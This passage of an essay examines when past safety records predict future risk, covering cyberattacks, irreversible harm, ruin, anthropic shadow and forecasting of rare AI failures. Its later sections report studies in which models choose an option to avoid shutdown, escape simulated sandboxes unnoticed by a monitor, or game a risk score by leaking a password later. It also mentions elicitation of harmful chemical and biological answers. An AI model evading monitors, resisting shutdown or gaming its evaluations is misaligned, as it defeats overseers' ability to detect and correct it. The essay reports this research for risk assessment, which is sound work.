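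Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagreed. He argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the hackers' use of one of Binance's internal AI tools. He said of the other steps that "none of it required a model". Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents carried out the theft, but thought its speed suggested that the hackers had used AI to improve their methods.

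Binance's account mostly supports Segal. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the hackers had been at work since June and that their tactics resembled dozens of North Korean attacks over the previous five years. Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026 and that about $2.85 billion of the stolen money was frozen. If the thieves keep the remaining $3.5 billion, they will have made an average of about $60 million per attempt, even though only one of the 58 succeeded. A campaign with that return would have been worth mounting even at what attacks cost before AI.

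If attacks have generally become cheaper, we should instead see break-ins at many smaller organisations that hackers used to ignore. The overloaded recovery firms and the growing number of reports fit that pattern, but neither is a proper count of victims. On the evidence so far, past attack rates probably no longer predict future ones, but the claim that economies can absorb the damage still stands. Binance lost more than most of the catastrophes on Johansmeyer's list cost, yet it resumed withdrawals within days and didn't pass the loss on to its customers.

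### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use the same AI systems, and they have some advantages because they have the source code, can search it before releasing a product, and can protect every user who installs a single fix. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, shared components that other programs build on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* compares this with the proof for a single operating system kernel, seL4, which took 20 person-years. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before it could complete the proofs.

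Proofs like these can give defenders a kind of assurance that, as Littlewood and Strigini found, testing cannot. A proof holds however cheap attacks become, because it covers every input within its scope, including those no one has tried. But that scope may be narrow. Some of the new proofs cover only particular kinds of error, and only for inputs up to a set size. They would not have prevented the Binance hack, in which the hackers deceived employees into letting them in.

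Finding a flaw also protects no one until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic says that people are struggling to check and repair bugs as fast as AI models discover them. If models find 1,000 flaws a month and engineers can fix 200, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows by 800 a month. Even a prompt fix doesn't protect users who haven't installed it. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft had released an update that would have stopped it. In the long run, defenders may well gain more from AI than attackers do, because a program has a limited number of flaws and developers could use cheap searches to find and fix most of them before release. The danger is greatest in the meantime, while attackers can use new tools to search old software that is still running.

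A defender who can't rely on a record of past attacks can measure the cost of a break-in by hiring people or running AI systems to attempt one. The HAWK result is one such measurement. But such measurements go out of date quickly. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, so a test that found nothing in the summer of 2025 would have been weak evidence of security by the summer of 2026.

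## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A company can usually restore its computers after a cyberattack, but nobody can bring back an extinct species. When a technology could cause harm that people can't undo, waiting may be better than adopting it now, even if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

Suppose a new technology brings a benefit worth 10 this year. From next year it will prove either benign, with a further benefit worth 100, or harmful, with a loss of 800. The chance that it is harmful is 10 percent, and people will find out at the end of this year whatever they do. The expected benefit is 10 plus 90 percent of 100, which makes 100, and the expected harm is 10 percent of 800, or 80. The harm-benefit ratio is therefore a favourable 0.8. But the best choice depends on whether people can change their minds:

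| Choice | This year | Later, if benign (90%) | Later, if harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 10 | 100 | −800 | 20 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Adopt now and withdraw if harmful | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

People who wait give up a certain gain of 10 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 800. If they can withdraw in time, they have no reason to wait.

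*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied this reasoning to the development of natural areas, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. An analyst who overlooked the coming news would expect the same odds next year and value waiting at only 90 − 80 = 10. The true value of waiting is 90, so the quasi-option value is 90 − 10 = 80.

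Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this 80 as a tax that the forgetful analyst should charge against immediate development. Irreversible projects can still be worth starting at once, and Arrow and Fisher never claimed otherwise. In the example, adopting now would be better if this year's benefit were more than 80 instead of 10.

### When only use reveals the harm

The example assumes that the news arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Myrick Freeman objected in 1984 that people may learn about some projects only by going ahead with them. In that case, people learn nothing by waiting. Waiting is then worth 10 and adopting now is worth 20, so adopting now becomes the better choice.

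Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic but thought it applied less often than Freeman suggested. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's plants for useful medicines without anyone cutting down the forest. Asbestos and CFCs differ in the same way. Doctors learned what asbestos does from people who had breathed it in, whereas Molina and Rowland worked out the danger of CFCs from their chemistry.

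Even when people have to use a technology to learn about it, a little use may be enough. Suppose a trial in 5 percent of places is certain to reveal any harm, but those places can't give up the technology afterward. The trial is worth 86.5, almost as much as waiting would be if people could learn about the harm without using the technology. But if the trial has only a 5 percent chance of revealing the harm, it is worth about 14.

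*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) assumes the second kind of learning, in which the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology. Under this assumption, the best plan in the example would be to adopt in about 56 percent of places this year and in the rest next year if no harm appeared. That plan is worth about 35. A small trial is therefore a good compromise for harms that show up reliably wherever people use the technology, but a poor one for rare harms. It is useless for a harm that takes thirty years to appear, unless the trial lasts that long.

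### How fast to adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend the example to a whole economy over many decades. They consider a technology, such as generative AI, that speeds up economic growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. In their illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will eventually happen, and if it does, it comes after 20 years on average. After a disaster, half the sectors using the technology can't give it up, and the yearly damage in a sector is one to five times what the technology produces there.

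In this model, a clean record lowers the estimated risk of disaster only slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then extend it to the others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent a year.

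In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. And when benefits are growing fast, most of them lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of the total. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. They warn that nobody knows the right values for the model's parameters. They chose their 20 percent figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

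The model also gives a condition for when a good record should stop governing policy. Businesses that don't pay for all the damage they might cause will adopt the technology too quickly, and a tax on its use can correct this. The right tax depends on the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, while each improvement in the technology increases the potential harm. The tax fades away only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows. Otherwise it eventually rises, even if the record stays clean.

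Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however much they use the technology. Gans shows that if people instead learn through use and can withdraw, even a moderately pessimistic regulator should adopt quickly, because fast adoption reveals the harm sooner. If they can't withdraw, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic regulator more cautious but can lead a pessimistic one to adopt a little.

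Each assumption is reasonable for a different kind of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman think people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. For example, researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI system will help someone write a computer virus. Gans points out that laboratory tests can't show how students will respond once every school has AI systems. For that kind of harm, researchers would learn more by trying the technology in some schools first than by waiting.

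### Ruin

In these models, the economy continues even after the worst outcome, but with a permanent loss. Ruin, by contrast, is a loss after which the activity, or the people affected, cannot continue. For example, a gambler who has lost everything can't win it back because he has nothing left to bet.

Small yearly chances of ruin add up. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.999 to the 100th power, or about 90.5 percent, so the chance of ruin is about 9.5 percent. Over a thousand years, it is about 63 percent.

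People learn very little about such a risk from a century without harm. Someone who began by thinking that a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and no risk at all were equally likely would, after a hundred safe years, still see a 47.5 percent chance that the risk was real. By the rule of three, a hundred safe years rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only yearly risks above about 3 percent.

Averages are also a poor guide when the same risk is taken repeatedly. Suppose a bet has a 99 percent chance of increasing a gambler's fortune by 5 percent and a 1 percent chance of wiping it out. Each bet raises the expected fortune by almost 4 percent. A gambler who stakes everything a hundred times has an expected fortune 48 times the original, but also a 63 percent chance of having nothing. The average is high because the gambler has a 37 percent chance of ending up with 131 times the original fortune.

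Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable, because anyone who keeps taking the risk will eventually be ruined. That follows if the yearly risk stays the same, but not if it falls fast enough. For example, if a risk of 0.1 percent a year halved every century, the chance of ruin ever happening would be only about 18 percent.

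### The precautionary principle and its critics

Taleb and colleagues propose a strict precautionary principle only for actions that might cause harm that spreads through a whole society or ecosystem and can't be undone. Supporters of such an action should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. For harm that stays local, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would use it for small-scale nuclear power, because a reactor accident does not spread across the world. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because these can cross with wild plants and farmers grow them over enormous areas.

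Some critics of genetically modified crops give no weight to the argument that the crops have caused no disaster so far. Someone who crosses a street in a blindfold and earmuffs may reach the other side, but that doesn't make crossing that way safe. Whether the crops could cause ruin on a global scale is a separate question that depends on biology. Most crops do badly without farmers, which makes an unstoppable spread less likely.

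Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. This argument has the same problem as Weitzman's dismal theorem. If every option, including doing nothing, carries some tiny chance of ruin, then every option is infinitely bad and the calculation can't rank them. They reply that the chance is practically zero for ordinary activities. But judging which chances are practically zero requires the kind of evidence about probabilities that their precautionary principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

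The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of this objection. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects strong forms of the principle because they lead "in no direction at all". Every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids everything. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) adds that delay causes irreversible losses too. If the government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can have the oil during those years.

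Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. That is a fair reply to the oil example, since delaying an oil field does not threaten civilisation. It works less well when delay leads to deaths. Golden rice is genetically modified to reduce vitamin A deficiency, which can blind and kill children. Taleb and colleagues say that other remedies exist, such as adding vitamins to food, but children who go without any remedy in the meantime also suffer irreversible harm. The reply fails altogether if refusing a technology also risks global ruin, as it might if the technology could stop an extreme pandemic.

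Sunstein thinks governments should pay something to keep their options open when they face an irreversible loss of uncertain size. Waiting is valuable because it keeps options open, but early action sometimes does that better. With climate change, this can mean acting before the evidence is complete, because some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries.

### Can survivors trust their own record?

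Taleb and colleagues also rely on a track record when they argue that nature's small changes are safe. Life on Earth has survived trillions of these changes over more than three billion years. But people could not have observed any other outcome, because they would not exist if life had died out.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that records of this kind understate the danger. Suppose 1,000 planets have intelligent life, each has a 50 percent chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption in the next million years, and life survives such an eruption one time in ten. About 500 planets have no eruption, and life survives on 50 of the 500 that do. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants to look back, only 50, or 9 percent, have an eruption in their record, although the true chance was 50 percent. The record understates the risk by a factor of 5.5. If no one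 could survive an eruption, the record would never contain one. Ćirković and colleagues call the hidden region of history the anthropic shadow. They conclude that when an event would certainly have killed everyone, people should have no confidence in estimates of its frequency based on history.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long our species has survived to estimate a limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as almost impossible. They think the rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, because at that rate the chance of surviving that long would be 10 percent.

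They then allowed for the possibility that people had to survive for a long time before they could study their own past. In their simplest model of this delay, the limits less than doubled. If extinction were very common, the few species that learned to do science would be those that had learned unusually quickly, so their histories would be short. A long history is therefore still evidence of safety, unless becoming scientific always takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

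Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary. People should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, even if they could not have found different evidence. Thomas imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. When she sees that life on Earth has survived for a very long time, she concludes that deadly eruptions are rare. People on Earth have the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion.

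A larger set of planets shows the error in the factor of 5.5. If a million planets have a 50 percent chance of an eruption in each period, and another million have a 1 in 11 chance, then after eleven periods about 540 of the dangerous planets and 38,600 of the safer ones will still have life and exactly one past eruption. An inhabitant who finds one eruption in eleven periods should therefore put the odds of living on a safer planet, where the true rate matches the record, at about 72 to 1. Survivors on the dangerous planets do see fewer eruptions than the true rate would predict, but there are very few of them.

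Thomas expects philosophers to dispute his claim that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the usual way even when the outcome affects how many observers ever exist. Still, his argument seems the stronger one. It means that survivors can treat their record as ordinary evidence of safety, but a short record is very weak evidence. The 81 years since the first use of nuclear weapons rule out only yearly risks of a civilisation-ending nuclear war above about 4 percent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their reassuring limits on risk don't cover dangers that early humans never faced.

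### Are the returns to science worth new biological dangers?

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks whether speeding up all of science is still a good idea. Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science has done about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science may also bring forward the day when terrorists can design viruses deadlier than any in nature.

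If these viruses could not end civilisation, science would win easily. They would have to kill an extra 0.15 percent of the world's population every year to cancel the benefits. That is about 12 million people a year, roughly one and a half times the average yearly toll of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Clancy compared this figure with forecasts from a 2022 tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks. Half were specialists in the risks, and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Their median answers differed widely:

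| Chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| By 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| By 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |

Clancy calculated from these and other answers that the experts expected about 20 times as many deaths a year as the superforecasters did. Even the experts' figure was well below 0.15 percent.

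Extinction changes the result. The experts' estimate of its yearly risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. With the experts' figure, in one version of Clancy's model, speeding up science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of the world's present welfare. The superforecasters' figure makes that threshold far higher, at 14,000 years if the loss is simply the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the future.

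Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But they earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, so trusting them here means assuming their skill carries over to a new kind of problem. The experts know more about the subject, but people who already fear engineered plagues may be more likely to study them. The two groups argued for months without coming close to agreement, so more discussion probably won't settle the question.

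How long the danger lasts also matters. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a larger economy creates more risk each year, but a richer society spends more on safety. Faster growth can then reduce the total risk, because people spend fewer years in the dangerous period. This is the case where the yearly chance of ruin falls fast enough for people to escape it.

### Bostrom's urn

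In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is an invention that, by default, destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but Bostrom thinks they have been lucky rather than careful. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew they would until physicists did the work. If anyone could have made a bomb by heating sand in a microwave oven, cities might not have lasted long.

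Suppose people have drawn 10,000 balls and none was black. If every draw is random and the urn never changes, then by the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 of the balls could be black. At that rate, the next 10,000 draws would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The record is even weaker evidence of safety if later inventions tend to be more powerful.

One objection to the urn is that an invention's colour isn't fixed. A cheap machine for making viruses is far more dangerous in a world without good vaccines than in one that can produce a new vaccine within weeks. Each draw can change the colour of the balls still in the urn, for better or worse, and people have some choice over what they draw next. So a long run of safe inventions may be due partly to earlier inventions that made later ones safer, and not only to luck. Bostrom agrees that the order matters, and has long argued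 for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

It is much less certain that people can control the order. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that good and bad uses of technology are too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought any such separation would break down within a decade. Clancy replies that even several years of separation could be valuable if defences were on the way. Suppose a new weapon carries a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe until a defence arrives in ten years. If people can delay the weapon by five years without delaying the defence, the total risk falls from 9.6 percent to 4.9 percent.

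## Predicting rare AI failures from smaller samples

For AI systems already in use, the record of harm comes mostly from the news. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* relies mainly on the AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news stories in many languages, records more incidents. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326.

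Neither the few hundred incidents a year nor the 55 percent rise in one year is a rate of harm, so neither gives a harm-benefit ratio. Both sides of the argument can still use these numbers, because the count looks tiny for a technology that more than a billion people use, while the rise looks alarming.

### What incident counts measure

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use does harm. Suppose the count rose 55 percent from 2024 to 2025 while reporting habits stayed the same. Harm per use would have fallen by 22 percent if use doubled, but risen by 29 percent if use grew by only 20 percent.

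To get a rate, Mengesha and colleagues ask how many harmful events happen in a given period among a group exposed to a particular danger. In their main example, the exposure is the number of conversations in which Americans turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harm is the number in which the chatbot encourages these thoughts or acts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but three of the twelve each described many cases, so the 2025 entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases. The increase is sixfold when counting entries and at least 5,000-fold when counting cases. The larger figure mostly reflects the publication of those three summaries, since the database had none like them for 2024.

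Exposure is often harder to measure than harm. Waymo's crash record is easy to interpret because miles driven are a natural unit of exposure. Deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) have no such unit, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. An analyst could divide the number of incidents by the number of fake files, the number of people who see them or the number of situations in which they could do damage. Nobody keeps a register of these totals.

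In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which draws on press coverage, with the official records on driverless cars that companies in California must file. They tried to work out from the database alone which phase the problem was in at each point, much as health officials track an epidemic. The results hardly agreed with those from the official data, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who read the same data did better and found turning points that did not show up in the statistical analysis.

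News coverage also depends on what interests journalists. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others shrink. A theme's share can fall because the harm has become rarer or because journalists have lost interest in it.

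Laws that require companies to report incidents could eventually provide better data, but so far they cover little. The EU requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but it does not require anyone to combine or publish them. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious events. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

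### The same model, used far more

Developers who test a model before release know how many queries, or messages to the model, they have tried, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the number that users will send. If a model handles 900 test queries without a bad answer, the rule of three excludes only failure rates above 1 in 300. At that rate, the model would give about 300 bad answers in 90,000 queries. A count of failures therefore gives very little reassurance even when the model stays the same and people only use it more, which should be the easiest case for the track-record argument.

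*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from each query. A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a request 9,999 times and give a dangerous answer on the next try. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces a particular bad behaviour. Researchers can measure this by sending the same query many times, or calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of a known bad answer. Like the eroded O-rings on the Space Shuttle, a high elicitation probability can warn people before anything goes wrong.

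The next step is to turn each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They draw the straight line that best fits these ten points and extend it to larger numbers of queries. If c and d are the numbers that describe the line, then

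score that one query in n exceeds = c + d × log n

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the expected worst score by the same amount. Extreme value theory, which Cirillo and Taleb used for epidemics, gives the reason to expect this straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. The pattern that gives a straight line is named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method.

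Here is an invented example with 1,000 test queries:

| Share of queries at least this risky | Chance of a bad answer from such a query | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |

The score rises by about 0.69 from each row to the next, which in this example halves the number of zeros in the chance of a bad answer. If the line continues, a test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have about a 0.6 percent chance of finding a bad one. With 100,000 queries, the chance would be about 43 percent. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing, but the elicitation probabilities would already show the source of the risk.

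### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples of them, and checked the forecasts against much larger samples. To save computation, they mostly measured the chance that a model would give one specific harmful answer. This understates the danger, because a model can phrase the same information in many ways.

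When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Broader tests on four models used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the elicitation probability of the single riskiest query. About 72 percent of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been off by far more than a factor of ten.

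Jones and colleagues compared the Gumbel-tail method with a simpler one, which fits a log-normal curve to the whole test sample and was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make developers overconfident. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query's risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. The log-normal curve depends mainly on typical queries, which are a poor guide to the worst ones. The researchers could check both methods' forecasts because they could generate the larger sample, whereas nobody could check which curve was right about epidemics larger than any on record.

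The researchers also forecast behaviour that no user had asked for. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and then asked it multiple-choice questions that included a bad option, such as one that would help it avoid being shut down. Their forecasts of the model's highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the test sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

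### Measuring very small chances

Researchers need tens of thousands of answers to a single query to measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer by repetition. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer. Researchers make an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model is to give it. Suppose the altered version gives a harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's chance of a harmful answer is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

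Importance sampling matched the results of plain repetition with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. 500 answers were enough to estimate a chance of around 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also showed how much a single answer can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests, and used another model to judge the answers:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
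|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on one try but not after 10,000. The figures in the right-hand column may be too high because the judge makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to get a harmful answer within 10,000 tries, even if the model never gave one. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

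Small changes in wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request, the riskiest rephrasing raised the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. A low estimate for one request is therefore weak evidence that the chance is also low when the request is worded differently.

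They then used 30 percent of the rephrased requests and accurately predicted the worst risk among the other 70 percent. This was a fairly easy test because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and because the split was random, so most requests would have had some versions in both groups. Jones and colleagues attempted much longer forecasts.

The shortcut also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outside researchers don't have for most leading commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. They think the method could extend to reasoning models and long conversations, but researchers studying conversations would also have to predict how users respond at each turn.

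### When the riskiest queries are of a rare kind

The Gumbel-tail method did worse on real conversations. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots, and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, in one of the worse cases by a factor of about 60.

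Their analysis helps explain the contrast with the earlier results. When researchers fit a line to only ten scores, chance variation pushes the forecast upwards on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. But the forecast can be too low if the true scores curve upwards away from the line, or if later use includes a rare and especially risky kind of query that the test lacked. If one query in 5,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of containing none, while 100,000 queries will contain about 20. Jones and colleagues had a model write all the queries for a substance from the same prompt, so their samples were probably more uniform than the messages people send.

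A better forecasting formula won't help if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small "test" group and a large "deployment" group, used the test group to forecast the worst scores in the deployment group, and adjusted the model to make the forecast more accurate.

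Training can make a model's failures easier to forecast by making them more likely. In one experiment, training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of a failure from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent. Schwarzer and Niekum prevented this in their main experiments by blocking adjustments that would make any individual query riskier.

In one of those experiments, a small language model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. Most queries were moderately hard to resist, but about 0.3 percent were much harder, so a test of 44 queries usually contained none of the hardest. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error nearly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training, which only lowered the risk of each query, cut the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds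 of training made leaks far rarer. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps, the training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training did.

The gains were smaller on the real toxic messages, where Schwarzer and Niekum used a gentler version of the training that barely changed the model. The squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of messages. They trained only models of at most 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 leaks from the untrained model.

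### More use, but not new uses

In Norton's terms, the fact that licenses these forecasts is that the model stays the same and later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. Where it holds, a developer has good reason to rely on a forecast for ten or a hundred times as much use, with a generous margin for error. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion would extend the line twice as far on its logarithmic scale.

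The assumption fails when people find new uses for a model. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated this by testing the password game with only the mildest type of query and then deploying the model on the others. The untrained model's squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Their training worked about as well under this shift as without it, but only because they could train on samples of the later queries, which a developer doesn't have for a use they haven't foreseen.

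People who want a bad answer also keep changing their wording until something works, and then they may share it. Suppose a model receives a million queries a day, and ten of them are a query that reliably gets a bad answer. If that query spreads online, it might make up 10,000 of the million. The model hasn't changed, and the forecast may have been correct for the original mix of queries. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the measurements on live queries to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk. This estimate would be a confidence horizon based on near misses, which developers could shorten as soon as users began to get closer to a bad answer.

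Even a perfect forecast would cover only behaviour that someone had thought to define and measure. It would give the chance of a bad answer but not how much damage the answer would do. It would also apply to only one model. A new version has its own elicitation probability for every query, so its developer has to measure them all again.

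## When a more capable AI makes the old record uninformative

A new model may also be able to do things that the old one could not. An AI system may have done no harm because it wasn't inclined to, or because it wasn't able to. A stronger system may still not be inclined to do harm, but it is more likely to be able to.

To separate the two, we can write the rate of harm as a product:

harm per task = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

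Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, tries to get around a security control in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, and 0.1 percent of these attempts succeed. It does harm once in 10 million tasks. If a later version makes attempts just as often but succeeds half the time, it does harm once in 20,000 tasks. Harm is now 500 times as frequent, even though the system is no more inclined to make the attempt.

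A company that ran the first version for a million tasks would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no harm, but its logs would contain about 100 failed attempts. If the logs showed no attempts, the rule of three would put the attempt rate below 3 in a million, and even a version that succeeded in half its attempts should cause harm in at most about 1.5 tasks per million. A record without attempts is therefore much better evidence about the next model than a record without harm.

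A record of past attempts isn't perfect evidence, because ability and disposition are not fully separate. A system that doesn't know how to get around a control is unlikely to try. When the danger is misuse, people try more often once they hear that attempts work, as they do when cyberattacks get cheaper.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, has measured in one experiment how often models try to escape and how often they succeed unnoticed. It told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives figures for the weakest sandbox. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused in 64 percent of runs. When it tried, it escaped unnoticed 45 percent of the time,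 compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That means it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. An earlier model that never refused would have escaped unnoticed in less than 15 percent, so the newer model's refusals may have done little more than offset its greater skill.

### From "it can't" to "we would stop it"

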